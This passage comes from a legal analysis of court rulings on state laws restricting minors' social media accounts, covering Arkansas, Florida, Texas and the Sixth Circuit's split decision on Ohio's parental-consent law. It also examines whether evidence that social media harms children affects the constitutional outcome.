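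Kuhl set out the test in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025). A California judge must exclude an opinion that is speculative or that the expert's sources don't support, but must not settle scientific disputes or choose between competing experts. Kuhl relied on a 2024 appeal about a man who developed lymphoma after years of breathing diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge had excluded the family's experts because no study linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed the decision, reasoning that population studies can only identify associations and that an expert has to judge whether an association is causal.

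The standard has limits. Kuhl contrasted the diesel case with one in which a court excluded an expert who blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure. The expert had relied on a single trial whose researchers warned that the result might be due to chance, and had ignored other human studies that found no link.

*Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reported that Kuhl recognised that many of the social media studies rested on correlations. In Louisiana, deGravelles counted this against the state. Kuhl had to decide whether a jury could hear the experts, while deGravelles was considering whether the state had proved its case. Even so, there is some tension between the two rulings. If an expert may reasonably infer causation from a body of correlational studies, a judge who dismisses her opinion has to explain why that inference fails, not just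 say that the studies are correlational.

A federal court in California is handling a parallel group of cases, *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation*. On February 9, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied summary judgment in one of them, brought by the school district of Breathitt County, Kentucky. It was to be the first bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge how juries will respond to the rest.

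Before the trial she had set for June, Gonzalez Rogers excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts. The companies could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to the Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial*. That would seriously handicap them before a jury that had heard from the district's experts. NetChoice has repeatedly won the constitutional cases without such testimony.

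### Why a verdict would not settle the constitutional question

Suppose a platform's design causes depression in 20 of every 1,000 teenagers who use it. One of the 20 could sue, show a jury her medical records and her history on the app, and deserve to win. Her win would not establish whether the state may restrict all 1,000, because the law might restrict the other 980 teenagers' speech without preventing any depression among them. A verdict for the company would be just as hard to generalise, since the plaintiff might be one of the 980.

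The jury in Kuhl's court also has a narrower question to decide, which is whether a company was negligent in designing or running its platform and whether that negligence was a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's injury. It doesn't have to consider whether parental controls would have worked as well, or how many adults would avoid a website that checked their age. Courts decided the Virginia and Louisiana cases on those questions, which concern narrow tailoring. A negligent company pays damages to the person it injured, whereas a parental-consent law restricts people who have not been injured and companies that have done nothing wrong.

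Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kuhl ruled that plaintiffs can't recover for harm from the posts themselves. They have to base their claims on features such as notifications or endless scrolling. A parental-consent law restricts children's access to both the features and the posts, so a verdict about the features would be more useful to a state defending a law on platform design than to one defending a law on who can open an account.

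Even then, the state would have to produce its own evidence. A verdict generally binds only the parties to the case, and jurors don't usually explain which expert they believed. The testimony and internal company documents from a trial could be more useful to a state than the verdict, because they might show how a particular feature affects teenagers in general.

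## Why did laws fall even where judges accepted that harm exists?

Other judges shared Judge deGravelles's view that a state could prove causation and still lose. He wrote that his Louisiana decision "breaks no new ground", according to Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Social Media Age Gate Law Hit by Permanent Injunction* (2025). By then, judges in Arkansas, Florida and Texas had blocked laws mainly because the laws restricted the wrong services or too much speech. Proof that social media causes depression would have changed little in those rulings. Evidence on other questions, such as whether parents can use the controls they already have, might have mattered more.

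### Arkansas and the shopping mall

Arkansas's Act 689 of 2023 required certain large platforms to check every user's age through an outside company and to get a parent's consent before giving a minor an account. NetChoice did not dispute that social media posed risks to minors' physical and mental well-being. It argued that the law was vague and burdened too much protected speech.

Judge Timothy Brooks of the Western District of Arkansas held a hearing in *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* on August 15, 2023. The state called a live witness, which is unusual in these cases: Tony Allen, an age-checking expert who later gave evidence for Georgia and Louisiana. Allen compared Facebook to a shopping mall, where people can read the news, share family photographs or review books. A British bill he had worked on would check ages only at the door of a harmful store, such as one selling pornography, while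 the Arkansas law would check them at the entrance to the mall.

Brooks recalled that his local mall once had a restaurant with a bar. Minors couldn't order a drink there, but they could go to the mall's bookstore. The state's lawyer replied that "the whole mall is a bar". This claim was hard to defend because the state had already agreed that platforms host a vast amount of speech that minors have a right to see. Brooks added that if social media was a bar, the law let parents drop their children off and never pick them up. The law required parental consent once and then limited neither the time children spent on a platform nor what they saw there.

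The list of covered platforms was also hard to explain. The state's lawyer said legislators had relied on figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. The law covered Facebook and Instagram, which had the most reports, but exempted Google, WhatsApp, Omegle and Snapchat, which had the next most. It covered Nextdoor, which had reported one case all year.

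Those figures were a poor measure of risk because they did not account for the number of users. A platform with 100 reports and 1 million users would look safer than one with 1,000 reports and 100 million users, even though its rate of reports per user would be ten times as high.

Allen, the state's witness, said that predators commonly used some of the exempt services. He also thought the law covered Snapchat, while the state's lawyer said it did not, and this disagreement helped persuade Brooks that the law was too vague. Brooks blocked it on August 31, the day before it was due to take effect. He leaned towards strict scrutiny but applied the more lenient intermediate scrutiny, and Arkansas still lost, largely because of its own witness and exhibit.

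### Arkansas's final loss on Act 689

The block became permanent on March 31, 2025. Brooks (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin*, wrote that unfettered access to social media "can and does harm minors" and that the record supported this well. He cited the Surgeon General's advisory, including the doubled risk among heavy users, which Judge Shelby had found insufficient in Utah. But Brooks did not ask whether the studies established causation, and the harm he had in mind included sexual exploitation by adults, which can be proved without population studies. His statement is therefore weaker support for the mental-health research than it sounds.

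This time Brooks applied strict scrutiny. The state defended its exemption for Snapchat by saying that the app does not encourage minors to connect with strangers, whereas Nextdoor does little to confirm who its users are. Brooks found no evidence that Snapchat did more to confirm its users' identities. He added that Snapchat's disappearing pictures seemed well suited to exchanging sexual images undetected.

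The state's other arguments had similar gaps. It said the risk to mental health rose with time spent online, but the law set no time limits and did not require platforms to tell parents about the limits they already offered. The state also complained that platforms collected too much data about children, but the law's age checks would have given platforms more accurate data for their algorithms and advertisers.

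Stronger evidence of harm would not have fixed these flaws, and it could have weakened the state's case. The more dangerous social media is, the harder it is for the state to explain why a law leaves out YouTube, or why one parent's permission removes the only safeguard.

### Arkansas tries to regulate the harm itself

Act 901, the design law described earlier, instead targets features that a platform knows, or should know, cause harms such as eating disorders, suicide or addiction. A separate provision penalises platforms that knowingly connect a child under 16 with content promoting suicide or self-harm, if the child then attempts suicide. Such a law seems to answer the complaint about harmless sites, because a platform that causes no harm would not violate it.

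In *NetChoice v. Griffin*, decided on December 15, 2025, Judge Brooks of the Western District of Arkansas blocked the state from enforcing the challenged law. He accepted that there was evidence of harm to adults as well as minors, but called the extent of that harm "largely beside the point". He explained that under Supreme Court precedent, speech does not lose its protection because a court thinks it does more harm than good.

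He objected mainly to the words "causes a user". Under that wording, a platform could be liable if a feature harmed one susceptible person, even if it was harmless to nearly everyone else. The state did not dispute NetChoice's claim that the law would then require platforms to withdraw the feature from all users, including adults. One article the state filed estimated that 5 to 10 percent of Americans use social media obsessively. On that estimate, banning an addictive algorithm would take it away from at least nine people without the problem for every one who had it.

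The law was also content-based, even though it was written in terms of results. If someone searches for ways to commit suicide, a platform that recommends more of the same may put that person in danger. To avoid liability, the platform would have to treat that search differently from a search for cat videos because of its subject. Arkansas argued that the law applied regardless of content, but mentioned in its brief algorithms "pushing certain types of content".

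Brooks considered the addiction clause separately and assumed that it was content-neutral. He thought the state could probably apply it to infinite scroll and autoplay, since users who had to click for more posts could still reach the same ones. But he thought restricting likes and recommendation algorithms would burden other people's speech or make posts harder to find. The clause covered all of these features, so it failed intermediate scrutiny.

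Brooks cited a business ethics article for the idea that giving users a natural place to stop may reduce compulsive use. In Utah, Shelby had found no evidence that removing autoplay would help. A well-run experiment on particular features could settle that disagreement, and a state could then write a law limited to the features tested.

Better research would be less likely to save the rest of Act 901, which Brooks also found too vague. He compared it to a Cincinnati ordinance, struck down by the Supreme Court in 1971, that punished groups on the sidewalk for annoying passers-by. People differ in how a video affects them, just as they differ in what annoys them. A study might show that an algorithm raises the risk of eating disorders across a million users, but the platform still would not know which of them will develop one. Since the law punished platforms for what they should have known,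 each new study could also require them to suppress more speech.

The suicide provision was probably clear enough, because it applied only to knowing and wilful violations, but it still failed strict scrutiny. Arkansas already had a law against encouraging another person's suicide, and the state did not explain why enforcing that law would work less well. Brooks could not block a related clause that lets parents sue platforms, because the officials in the case had no power to enforce it.

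### Florida: one law, two readings

Florida's HB 3 avoids some of Arkansas's mistakes. It has no exemptions for news, sports or entertainment, and a platform must meet four conditions before the law applies:

- Users can post content or see what other users post or do.
- Algorithms use data about users to select what they see.
- The platform has at least one listed feature, such as infinite scroll, autoplay or a public count of likes.
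- At least 10 percent of its daily users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more a day on it.

A platform with a million daily users under 16 therefore meets the last condition if 100,000 of them stay that long.

In June 2025 Judge Mark Walker agreed with Florida that the law was content-neutral. But he wrote that the restrictions were too blunt to survive intermediate scrutiny, even assuming the state had an interest in regulating these platforms. He stressed that young people have a right to learn, protest and attend religious services without their parents' permission. He blocked the account ban and the consent rule. Platforms still had to delete a child's account if a parent asked, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida's Teen Social Media Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025) reported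 that in August he also refused to order Snapchat to comply with the law.

The Eleventh Circuit voted 2–1 to stay Walker's injunction on November 25, 2025. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, Judge Elizabeth Branch (2025) accepted Walker's choice of test but rejected his main reasons for finding that the law failed it.

| Issue | Walker | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | A 2017 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sex offenders using social media | That ban was far broader; Florida's minors can still use other platforms, or view posts without an account |
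| A youth version without addictive features | Still off limits if the adult version has them | Not covered by the law |
| The two-hour threshold | Heavy users may not be addicted and may simply want to read or say more | Where to set the threshold is for legislators to decide |
| Parental controls | Florida should teach parents to use them | Florida could reasonably conclude that this would work less well |

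Only the second row is purely about what the statute means. Branch's reading makes the law much narrower, because a company could keep its young users by switching off the listed features for them. The threshold and the parental controls raise factual questions that research could help answer, such as how many children who spend two hours a day on an app have tried to cut down and failed. Branch did not require Florida to answer those questions first. She reasoned that, under intermediate scrutiny, a judge may not reject a law just because a less restrictive alternative might also work.

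Judge Robin Rosenbaum's dissent called the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face". She considered it content-based because it covers sites where members of the public talk to each other, such as YouTube, but not Hulu or Disney+, which have many of the same features. Branch argued that the law singles out a form of expression, not a subject. Rosenbaum replied that it closes off every form, since a child without an account can't post, comment or send a message.

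Rosenbaum also thought the law would fail intermediate scrutiny, mainly because of its effect on adults. Under Florida's regulations, a platform can protect itself from liability by checking all its users' ages. She expected this to make people, possibly even those outside Florida, identify themselves before discussing politics, religion or family matters. Branch agreed that age checks burden adults, but relied on *Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court had called a similar burden modest.

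Rosenbaum also noticed an odd fallback clause. If a court blocks the consent rule for 14- and 15-year-olds, they become subject to the total ban for younger children. A partial victory for the platforms could leave those teenagers worse off.

None of this depended on whether social media harms children. The stay let Florida enforce the law during its appeal, and White reported in October 2026 that the state had won another ruling allowing enforcement.

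### Texas and the list of harmful topics

If restricting a whole platform is too broad, a state might restrict only the harmful material on it. Brooks had suggested in 2023 that the British plan to check ages for particular content was closer to what the Supreme Court allows. Texas's HB 18 took a version of that approach, requiring platforms to keep known minors from seeing material that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying, grooming and several other things. Platforms had to keep a list of such material, filter that material out and have people check that the filters worked.

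Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas blocked the filtering duty in August 2024, in a case brought by trade associations, and again on February 7, 2025, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*. The plaintiffs in the second case included a 16-year-old who feared losing access to R.E.M.'s song "Everybody Hurts" because it refers to suicide, and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder.

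Pitman wrote that the filtering duty was "as content based as it gets". He accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in keeping minors away from material that facilitates sexual abuse. But the law might also cover an argument for legalising drugs or a defence of physician-assisted suicide, and he saw no compelling interest in hiding those. Listing a topic as harmful did not make all speech about it harmful. The law also left its key words undefined, so a cautious platform would probably block too much.

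The law also left the same material available elsewhere. A teenager could read the philosopher Peter Singer's argument for assisted suicide on Google Books but could not watch him make it on YouTube.

Texas had also banned targeted advertising to minors on covered platforms. Pitman found that the state had described the general dangers of social media without explaining what was wrong with targeted advertising in particular. Texas agreed that blocking a university's scholarship announcement would be absurd, and asked him to read the ban as covering only paid advertising. He declined because the word "paid" was not in the statute.

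An appeals court later kept the filtering duty blocked on other grounds, but Pitman's reasoning still leaves states with a difficult choice between a law aimed at harmful topics, which faces strict scrutiny, and one aimed at whole platforms, which also restricts speech that harms nobody. *Paxton* lets states avoid strict scrutiny for material that is obscene for minors, but most posts about dieting or depression are not. Florida regulated features rather than topics, and so far that approach has worked best on appeal.

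### Are parental controls enough?

NetChoice most often suggests that parents can already do what these laws are meant to do. In Arkansas, it listed controls on phones, home routers, web browsers and the platforms themselves that let parents block an app, limit the hours a child spends on it, or turn off the internet at night. Unlike an age check, these tools don't require adults to identify themselves, and they leave the decision to each family.

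Arkansas answered with Allen's evidence that many parents don't know about parental controls or how to use them, and that some children get around them. Brooks replied that the state could tell parents about the tools, and that it had offered no evidence that this would fail. Pitman made a similar criticism of Texas. Branch instead saw parents' low use of the controls as a good reason for Florida to try something stronger.

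Better evidence could help a state most on the question of whether parental controls make a law unnecessary. Suppose 1,000 parents want to limit their children's social media use but only 300 have set up any controls. If a year-long information campaign raises that number only to 320, the state has a strong reply to NetChoice, but if it raises the number to 800, the state will struggle to explain why it needs a law. The state would also have to show that its own law worked better, and Australia's early results suggest that children can get around age checks too.

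A survey cannot show that parental controls have failed by counting parents who know about them and decide not to use them. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court objected that California's law served what the state thought parents "ought to want". No study can give the state a right to overrule those parents.

### Why exempt services with the same features?

Florida defended exempting some services by arguing that a legislature may deal with one part of a problem at a time, and Judge Branch agreed. This argument works better under intermediate scrutiny, where judges worry mainly about laws that restrict too much. Under strict scrutiny, the state usually has to show that the exempt services are less dangerous.

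Arkansas tried to do that for Act 901. NetChoice pointed out that Netflix could keep showing *13 Reasons Why*, a drama that depicts a suicide, while YouTube might be liable for recommending clips from it. The state replied that researchers and whistleblowers had not linked Netflix to the same widespread harm. But Brooks cited against the state an article it had filed, which associated internet addiction in general with suicidal thoughts.

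A direct comparison would be more persuasive. Researchers could test whether autoplay keeps teenagers awake longer on a social media app than on a streaming service with similar videos. If it did, the state would have a reason to regulate the app and not the streaming service. But research can't justify an exemption that has nothing to do with risk. None of Arkansas's sources suggested that platforms became dangerous only when their owners earned $100 million a year, the threshold in Act 689.

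### Why restrict harmless material?

States have struggled most with this objection when the danger they describe comes from particular posts. If the problem is content that encourages self-harm, keeping children away from book reviews and family photographs does not solve it. More research on the dangerous posts would only strengthen the case for a narrower law.

The objection is weaker if the harm comes from the way a platform works. A child who can't stop scrolling may lose as much sleep over harmless videos as harmful ones, so it would make sense to regulate scrolling whatever the videos show. Good evidence that a platform's design causes harm would help a state defend a law like Florida's, but not restrictions on sites that lack the harmful feature. Even for sites that have it, a judge might ask why the state hadn't simply required them to turn it off.

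## Why did the Sixth Circuit side with Ohio on the same record?

On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result from Judge Marbley on the same exhibits. Each of the three judges wrote an opinion, and two voted for Ohio for different reasons, but the court did not hold that Ohio had proved social media harms children. Judge Eric Clay thought the state's evidence was enough to satisfy strict scrutiny. Judge Alice Batchelder thought NetChoice had not established enough about what the law covers to challenge it as a whole, so she never decided whether the evidence was sufficient. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He accepted that social media harms minors but would have struck down the law anyway.

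### The record

The two sides had agreed to skip discovery, use no expert testimony, and treat the preliminary-injunction exhibits as admissible, so nobody cross-examined a scientist and no company had to hand over its internal research.

Ohio's exhibits concerned three kinds of harm. On health, the state had the Surgeon General's advisory and the study by Amy Orben and colleagues. On sexual exploitation, it had an affidavit from an investigator of online crimes against children and a survey of research on grooming. It also objected to the contracts children accept when they open accounts. Facebook's terms, for example, let Meta copy and modify whatever a user posts, and they require users to sue in certain California courts while leaving Meta free to sue elsewhere.

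NetChoice's witnesses described how its members' websites work and what tools they offer parents. On the science, NetChoice mostly argued that Ohio had not shown causation. Batchelder noted that NetChoice did not otherwise refute the harms the state described.

### Who may assert the rights of teenagers?

Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not assert the rights of its members' young users, and that ruling affected almost everything else in the case. To have third-party standing, a plaintiff must usually have a close relationship with the people whose rights it asserts, and something must hinder those people from suing for themselves. Courts relax these requirements in free-speech cases because people may stay silent rather than risk challenging a law. In 1988, for instance, the Supreme Court let booksellers rely on the rights of their adult customers to challenge a Virginia law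 on the display of sexual material.

Clay thought this case was different because NetChoice's members make money from the attention that Ohio considers harmful. He reasoned that a well-informed child might want the law's protection, and no child was in court to say so. He relied on a 1991 case in which another appeals court refused to let a New Jersey county assert Warner Brothers' right to film in a courthouse. The county wanted the fee, but the studio might have had good reasons not to sue. Clay stressed that he was not questioning doctors' ability to assert their patients' rights.

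Batchelder rejected Clay's method, which balanced several factors, but reached the same result. She saw Ohio's statute as a consumer-protection law that put the companies and their young customers on opposite sides. She also thought minors could sue for themselves, as a group of them had done in Texas.

Ritz asked only whether the companies would defend this particular right about as well as the teenagers would. He thought they would, because they profit from having teenagers on their platforms. His best precedent was *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which an alcohol seller challenged a law that let women buy at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Supreme Court let the seller assert the young men's rights, even though it profited from selling to them and drinking harmed some of them. Batchelder replied that the Court had not considered conflicts of interest in that case. Clay distinguished ordinary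 sellers from platforms, which sign children up for lasting relationships under one-sided contracts.

The disagreement matters because it determines whose rights the court considers. Suppose Ohio's law covers 100 services, of which 60 choose what their users see and 40 only carry messages between users. A teenager whose parents refuse consent loses the chance to speak on all 100. But a company that only carries messages may not be expressing anything itself. If only the companies' rights count, the law might be unconstitutional for the 60 services and valid for the other 40, and a court would need to know the real numbers.

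Leaving out the teenagers' rights also makes the burden look smaller. Clay accepted that some children would not get consent, but he treated this mainly as a reduction in the platforms' audience and called the consent requirement "a marginal burden". That may be true for a company that loses some users, but a 15-year-old whose parents say no cannot open an account.

### Clay's comparison with *Brown*

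Clay agreed with Marbley that the law was content-based. It exempted certain news sites and directed officials to consider factors such as a website's subject matter and music when deciding whether children were likely to use it. Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and NetChoice argued that *Brown* required Ohio to prove causation.

Clay answered that Ohio's evidence was better than California's flawed studies, which had found only tiny effects. Ohio had findings by the Surgeon General and other researchers that linked social media to depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. NetChoice also had not pointed to evidence that other media were just as harmful, and such evidence had counted against California.

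The seriousness of the harm is the strongest of these points, but it is not evidence of causation. Clay never found that Ohio had shown a direct causal link. He wrote that much of the research established only correlation and that "some experiments" pointed to social media as a cause of harm to minors. He named none of them and cited only a 2022 magazine article about Instagram, without giving a page in the record.

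The comparison with other media is even weaker, because it works only if NetChoice had to produce the evidence, and the burden was on the state. To show that Instagram was worse for teenagers than television, Ohio could have filed a study comparing the two.

Clay also relied on a rule that a state needs less evidence if the harm it describes is "neither novel nor implausible". He took the rule from a 2024 Sixth Circuit decision about foreign money in Ohio's ballot campaigns. It goes back to *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on campaign contributions under a test less demanding than strict scrutiny.

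Clay's rule makes sense in ordinary life. Few people would ask for an experiment before believing that a teenager who scrolls until 2 a.m. will be tired at school, but they would want good evidence that scrolling damages her hearing. But California could have used the same rule in *Brown*. People had worried about violent entertainment for more than a century, and it was plausible that a violent game might make a child more aggressive. The Supreme Court still held that ambiguous proof was not enough. The rule explains why a judge might accept Ohio's evidence, but it does little to distinguish Ohio's case from *Brown*.

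### A factual dispute that produced no trial

Clay argued that NetChoice's criticisms of the studies would at most create a factual dispute. That is a somewhat persuasive reason to overturn Marbley's ruling.

But both sides had asked for summary judgment, and the panel told the trial court to enter judgment for Ohio. A court considering the state's request must draw reasonable inferences in NetChoice's favour. If the evidence left room for a real dispute about causation, and the case depended on the answer, neither side should have won without a trial. Clay did not explain why the dispute would stop NetChoice from winning but not Ohio.

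Batchelder thought NetChoice had not supplied facts it needed for its own claim, so Ohio could win even if nobody knew whether social media caused depression.

### Did the law fit the problem?

Ohio also had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means of protecting children. NetChoice suggested telling parents about the controls they already have. Clay thought this would not work, because children can get online in many ways without their parents' knowledge, and parents can't set limits on a platform they have never heard of. If a platform must get consent in advance, parents at least learn that it exists.

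That is a sensible argument, but it depends on children giving their real ages. Ohio's lawyer had told Marbley that this was "a self-reporting statute", so a platform would not have to check whether a child who claimed to be 16 was lying. Batchelder was the only judge who mentioned this. Self-reporting helps Ohio because adults would not have to show identification, but a child who wants to hide an account from her parents could enter a false birthday.

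Clay was also untroubled that the law would let a child use a dangerous platform once a parent agreed, because he reasoned that involving parents would "inherently mitigate" the danger. He cited no study for this. Researchers could test the claim by comparing children whose parents had signed a consent form with similar children whose parents had not, to see whether the first group slept better or spent less time online.

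NetChoice also objected that the law covered sites without the features Ohio blamed. Clay replied that NetChoice had not made clear which of its members ran such sites. But six pages earlier he had quoted a co-owner of Dreamwidth, who said the site did not use algorithms to predict what each user would want to see. He also doubted whether a site without such features would have any protected speech at stake. This doubt makes sense only if the speech in question is the company's, because Dreamwidth's users write posts whether or not an algorithm sorts them.

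Finally, Clay adopted Ohio's reading of the law as a rule about contracts. Under this reading, a platform could avoid penalties if it let children in without requiring them to accept any terms. That would narrow the law, but it would also let such a platform keep endless scroll and notifications for children of any age.

### Batchelder's reading of the evidence

Batchelder gave the fullest account of the research, although her vote did not depend on it. She described the doubled risk among heavy users, the study of Facebook's spread across colleges, and the trial in which people quit Facebook for four weeks. But she wrote that the record did not "universally" point to a causal relationship. She quoted the Surgeon General's caveat that most earlier research was correlational. She also quoted the Orben study, which Ohio itself had filed, as saying that reviews had found small or negligible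 links with well-being and that experiments had produced mixed results.

She also said that moderate, supervised use might be better for some older children than no use or heavy use. If so, a law that leads some parents to refuse consent could do harm as well as good.

Two things made her more sympathetic to Ohio. The first was the Surgeon General's complaint that technology companies have not shared enough of their data. However, Ohio had given up its best chance of getting some of that data by agreeing to skip discovery.

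The second was that NetChoice had not answered Ohio's claim that companies design their platforms to be addictive. Ohio quoted a former executive of a large NetChoice member, who told Congress that his company had copied the tobacco industry and set out to make its product addictive. His testimony is better evidence about design than a survey of teenagers could be, but he gave it at a 2020 hearing on social media and extremism, not on children's health. It also doesn't establish how many children became addicted, or whether requiring parental consent would help them.

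Batchelder concluded that the correlation was significant enough to draw the attention of researchers, the Surgeon General and many state legislatures. Under *Turner*, that might help show lawmakers had acted reasonably. It would not satisfy *Brown*, because widespread concern about a harm does not prove its cause. She did not say which test Ohio had to meet, though she doubted strict scrutiny was the right one.

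### Why Batchelder ruled for Ohio

She decided the First Amendment claim under *Moody*, which required NetChoice to supply the facts needed to compare the law's valid and invalid applications. The Supreme Court decided *Moody* one week after the parties in Ohio finished their summary judgment briefs. Marbley asked whether they wanted to reopen discovery or add to the briefs. NetChoice said the record was sufficient. Ohio disagreed, but said NetChoice was responsible for the shortfall.

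Batchelder agreed with Ohio. She could not tell which of NetChoice's members' services the law covered, let alone which of other companies' services. Some might only deliver private messages, which raise different questions from a curated feed. She saw no reason to give NetChoice another chance, because it had been a party in *Moody* and knew what the decision required.

Marbley had avoided this comparison by reasoning that the law raised the same issue on every website, since each one had to turn away children who lacked parental consent, and Ritz agreed. Batchelder thought that argument depended on the children's rights, which NetChoice could not assert, and she did not decide whether it would succeed if a suitable plaintiff made it. Her opinion leaves room for a teenager to bring the same challenge, or for a company to challenge the law as it applies to one of its services.

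### Ritz's dissent

Ritz quoted Judge Brooks's statement in the Arkansas case about harm to minors and said he did not doubt it. He objected that Ohio's remedy did not match the harm, without trying to show that the research was weak.

Once a parent consents, the child can use the platform all night, every night. Ritz could not see how requiring consent would prevent poor sleep, bullying or addiction unless the parent refused. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court made a similar point about a law that let children have violent games whenever a parent bought them. Ritz thought that reasoning applied even if Ohio's evidence of harm was stronger.

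He also doubted that platforms could tell who was giving consent. One permitted method is a call to a toll-free number staffed by trained people, who have no obvious way of knowing whether the caller is the child's mother or an older friend. If Ohio was worried about unfair contracts, he added, it could have banned the unfair terms directly, without keeping anyone off a website.

Clay answered the first objection by saying that asking for consent makes parents pay attention. It might, since a parent who has just learned about an account may monitor it. But under strict scrutiny the restriction must be necessary, and notifying parents might have had much the same effect without giving them a veto. The dissent is more persuasive on this point, and stronger evidence that social media causes depression would not change that.

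### What two judges agreed on

| Question | Clay | Batchelder | Ritz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should win? | Ohio | Ohio | NetChoice |
| Can NetChoice assert minors' rights? | No | No | Yes |
| Did the facial free-speech challenge succeed? | No, the law is valid | No, the record is too thin | Yes |
| Is the law too vague on its face? | No | No | Did not decide |
| Could the court reach the merits on this record? | Yes | No | Yes |
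| Does strict scrutiny apply? | Yes | Doubted it, did not decide | Yes |
| Does the law satisfy strict scrutiny? | Yes | Did not decide | No |

Judges Clay and Batchelder agreed on the outcome, on third-party standing, and on the failure of both facial challenges, but they rejected the vagueness claim for different reasons. Clay held that a law fails for vagueness only if it is vague in all its applications. Batchelder doubted that rule and thought the phrase "targets children" was clear enough.

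Only Clay found that the law satisfied strict scrutiny, and Ritz disagreed with him. A majority favored applying strict scrutiny, but it included the dissenter, whose views do not count toward the court's holding. The case therefore gives trial judges in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee no majority answer on how much evidence a state needs.

Some accounts of the case go further than Batchelder did. The legal blog internetcases wrote that the court held the law to be narrowly tailored, and CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* reported that the panel had found the law "not unconstitutional". Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026) reported, more accurately, that the challengers had failed to prove the law unconstitutional.

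The parties also misdescribed the ruling. NetChoice announced that the court had lifted a preliminary injunction, but Marbley's injunction was permanent. In *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026), Ohio Attorney General Andy Wilson said the court had agreed that parents should get a say in "what kids see online", but two of the three judges had not endorsed that policy. His description is also awkward for Ohio because Clay had distinguished *Brown* partly on the ground that Ohio's law did not control what children could see.

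### Do the criticisms hold up?

The law professor Clay Calvert recognised that the two judges who sided with Ohio disagreed with each other. He also objected, accurately, that Judge Clay skipped *Brown*'s causation test. Even if *Brown* created no such test, Judge Clay's standard is hard to reconcile with *Brown*'s rule that the state bears the risk of uncertainty.

Calvert also called the ruling on third-party standing an outlier. Ritz listed six decisions, including one by the Fifth Circuit, that let trade associations assert young users' rights in challenges to similar laws. Batchelder replied that the decisions still in force either did not discuss conflicts of interest or wrongly dismissed them. She may be right about those cases, but the panel did depart from them, as Calvert said.

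Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt was harsher. His post, collected in Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*, treated Clay's opinion as the majority's throughout. He described its opening pages as a series of "cherry-picked" horror stories that left out the evidence on the other side. Calvert quoted this criticism with approval.

The opening pages are one-sided, but less so than the criticism suggests. Clay listed benefits that platforms claim to offer, such as community and education, and quoted the Surgeon General's view that social media helps some children. He also admitted that much of the evidence was correlational. But he left out research that found little or no harm, including findings that Batchelder quoted from Ohio's own exhibit. The criticism is fair to that extent, though it does not apply to her.

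Masnick also wrote that the Surgeon General's advisory admits there is no causal evidence of harm. That is wrong, because the advisory cites the Facebook study and two randomised trials. A more accurate objection would be that none of these studies focused on children under 16, whom Ohio's law covers.

His position on verification was stronger. NetChoice had argued that platforms would struggle to confirm that the person giving consent was the child's parent. Clay answered in one sentence that this would "not necessarily present such a great challenge", and gave no reason.

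Reason's *6th Circuit Backs Ban on Ohio Minors Using Social Media* (2026) objected to another of Clay's lines, that the law raised no meaningful concerns about "muting valuable protected discourse". Clay wrote this in his discussion of standing, where he was asking whether fear or stigma would make minors censor themselves. He was not denying that the law affects speech, and he later held that it did burden protected speech. Even in context, the line is hard to defend, because a teenager who has no account because her parents refused is just as silent on that platform as one who is afraid to post.

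### The route to the Supreme Court

NetChoice asked the Sixth Circuit to reconsider, calling the decision "egregiously wrong", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026). The court refused on August 5, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026). On August 11, NetChoice asked the court to suspend the ruling so the group could go to the Supreme Court, and the same three judges agreed on August 17.

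NetChoice's *Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate* (2026) previews its case, noting that Clay "alone" thought the law survived strict scrutiny and arguing that protecting children could not require a state to restrict everything from YouTube to Goodreads. It also cites Justice Kavanaugh's view in *NetChoice, LLC v. Lynn Fitch* (2025) that Mississippi's similar law was probably unconstitutional.

NetChoice says the panel's ruling on third-party standing created a conflict with other appeals courts, and such conflicts are one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case. It adds that the only plaintiffs in *Brown* were trade associations, yet the Court relied on the rights of minors who wanted to buy games. This is a good point, although the Court did not discuss whether the associations could assert those rights.

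The divided reasoning casts doubt on NetChoice's claim that the Ohio case is a strong one for settling whether states can restrict minors' access to social media. The justices could agree with Batchelder that the record is thin, or rule only on standing, without deciding how much evidence a state needs. But disagreement among the lower courts has grown since NetChoice filed its motion. The Eleventh Circuit has since decided two of the pending appeals that NetChoice listed, from Florida and Georgia, both in favour of the states.

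The August order in *NetChoice, LLC v. David Yost* keeps Ohio from enforcing the law until the Supreme Court disposes of the case, as long as NetChoice files its petition within 90 days of the final judgment. Under the Supreme Court's rules, that period is counted from the refusal to reconsider, so it ran to November 3, 2026, although a justice can extend the deadline by up to 60 days. In the latest report, on October 23, MediaPost described a new NetChoice filing that previewed the petition but said the petition itself was still to come.

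## When do courts decide without weighing the evidence?

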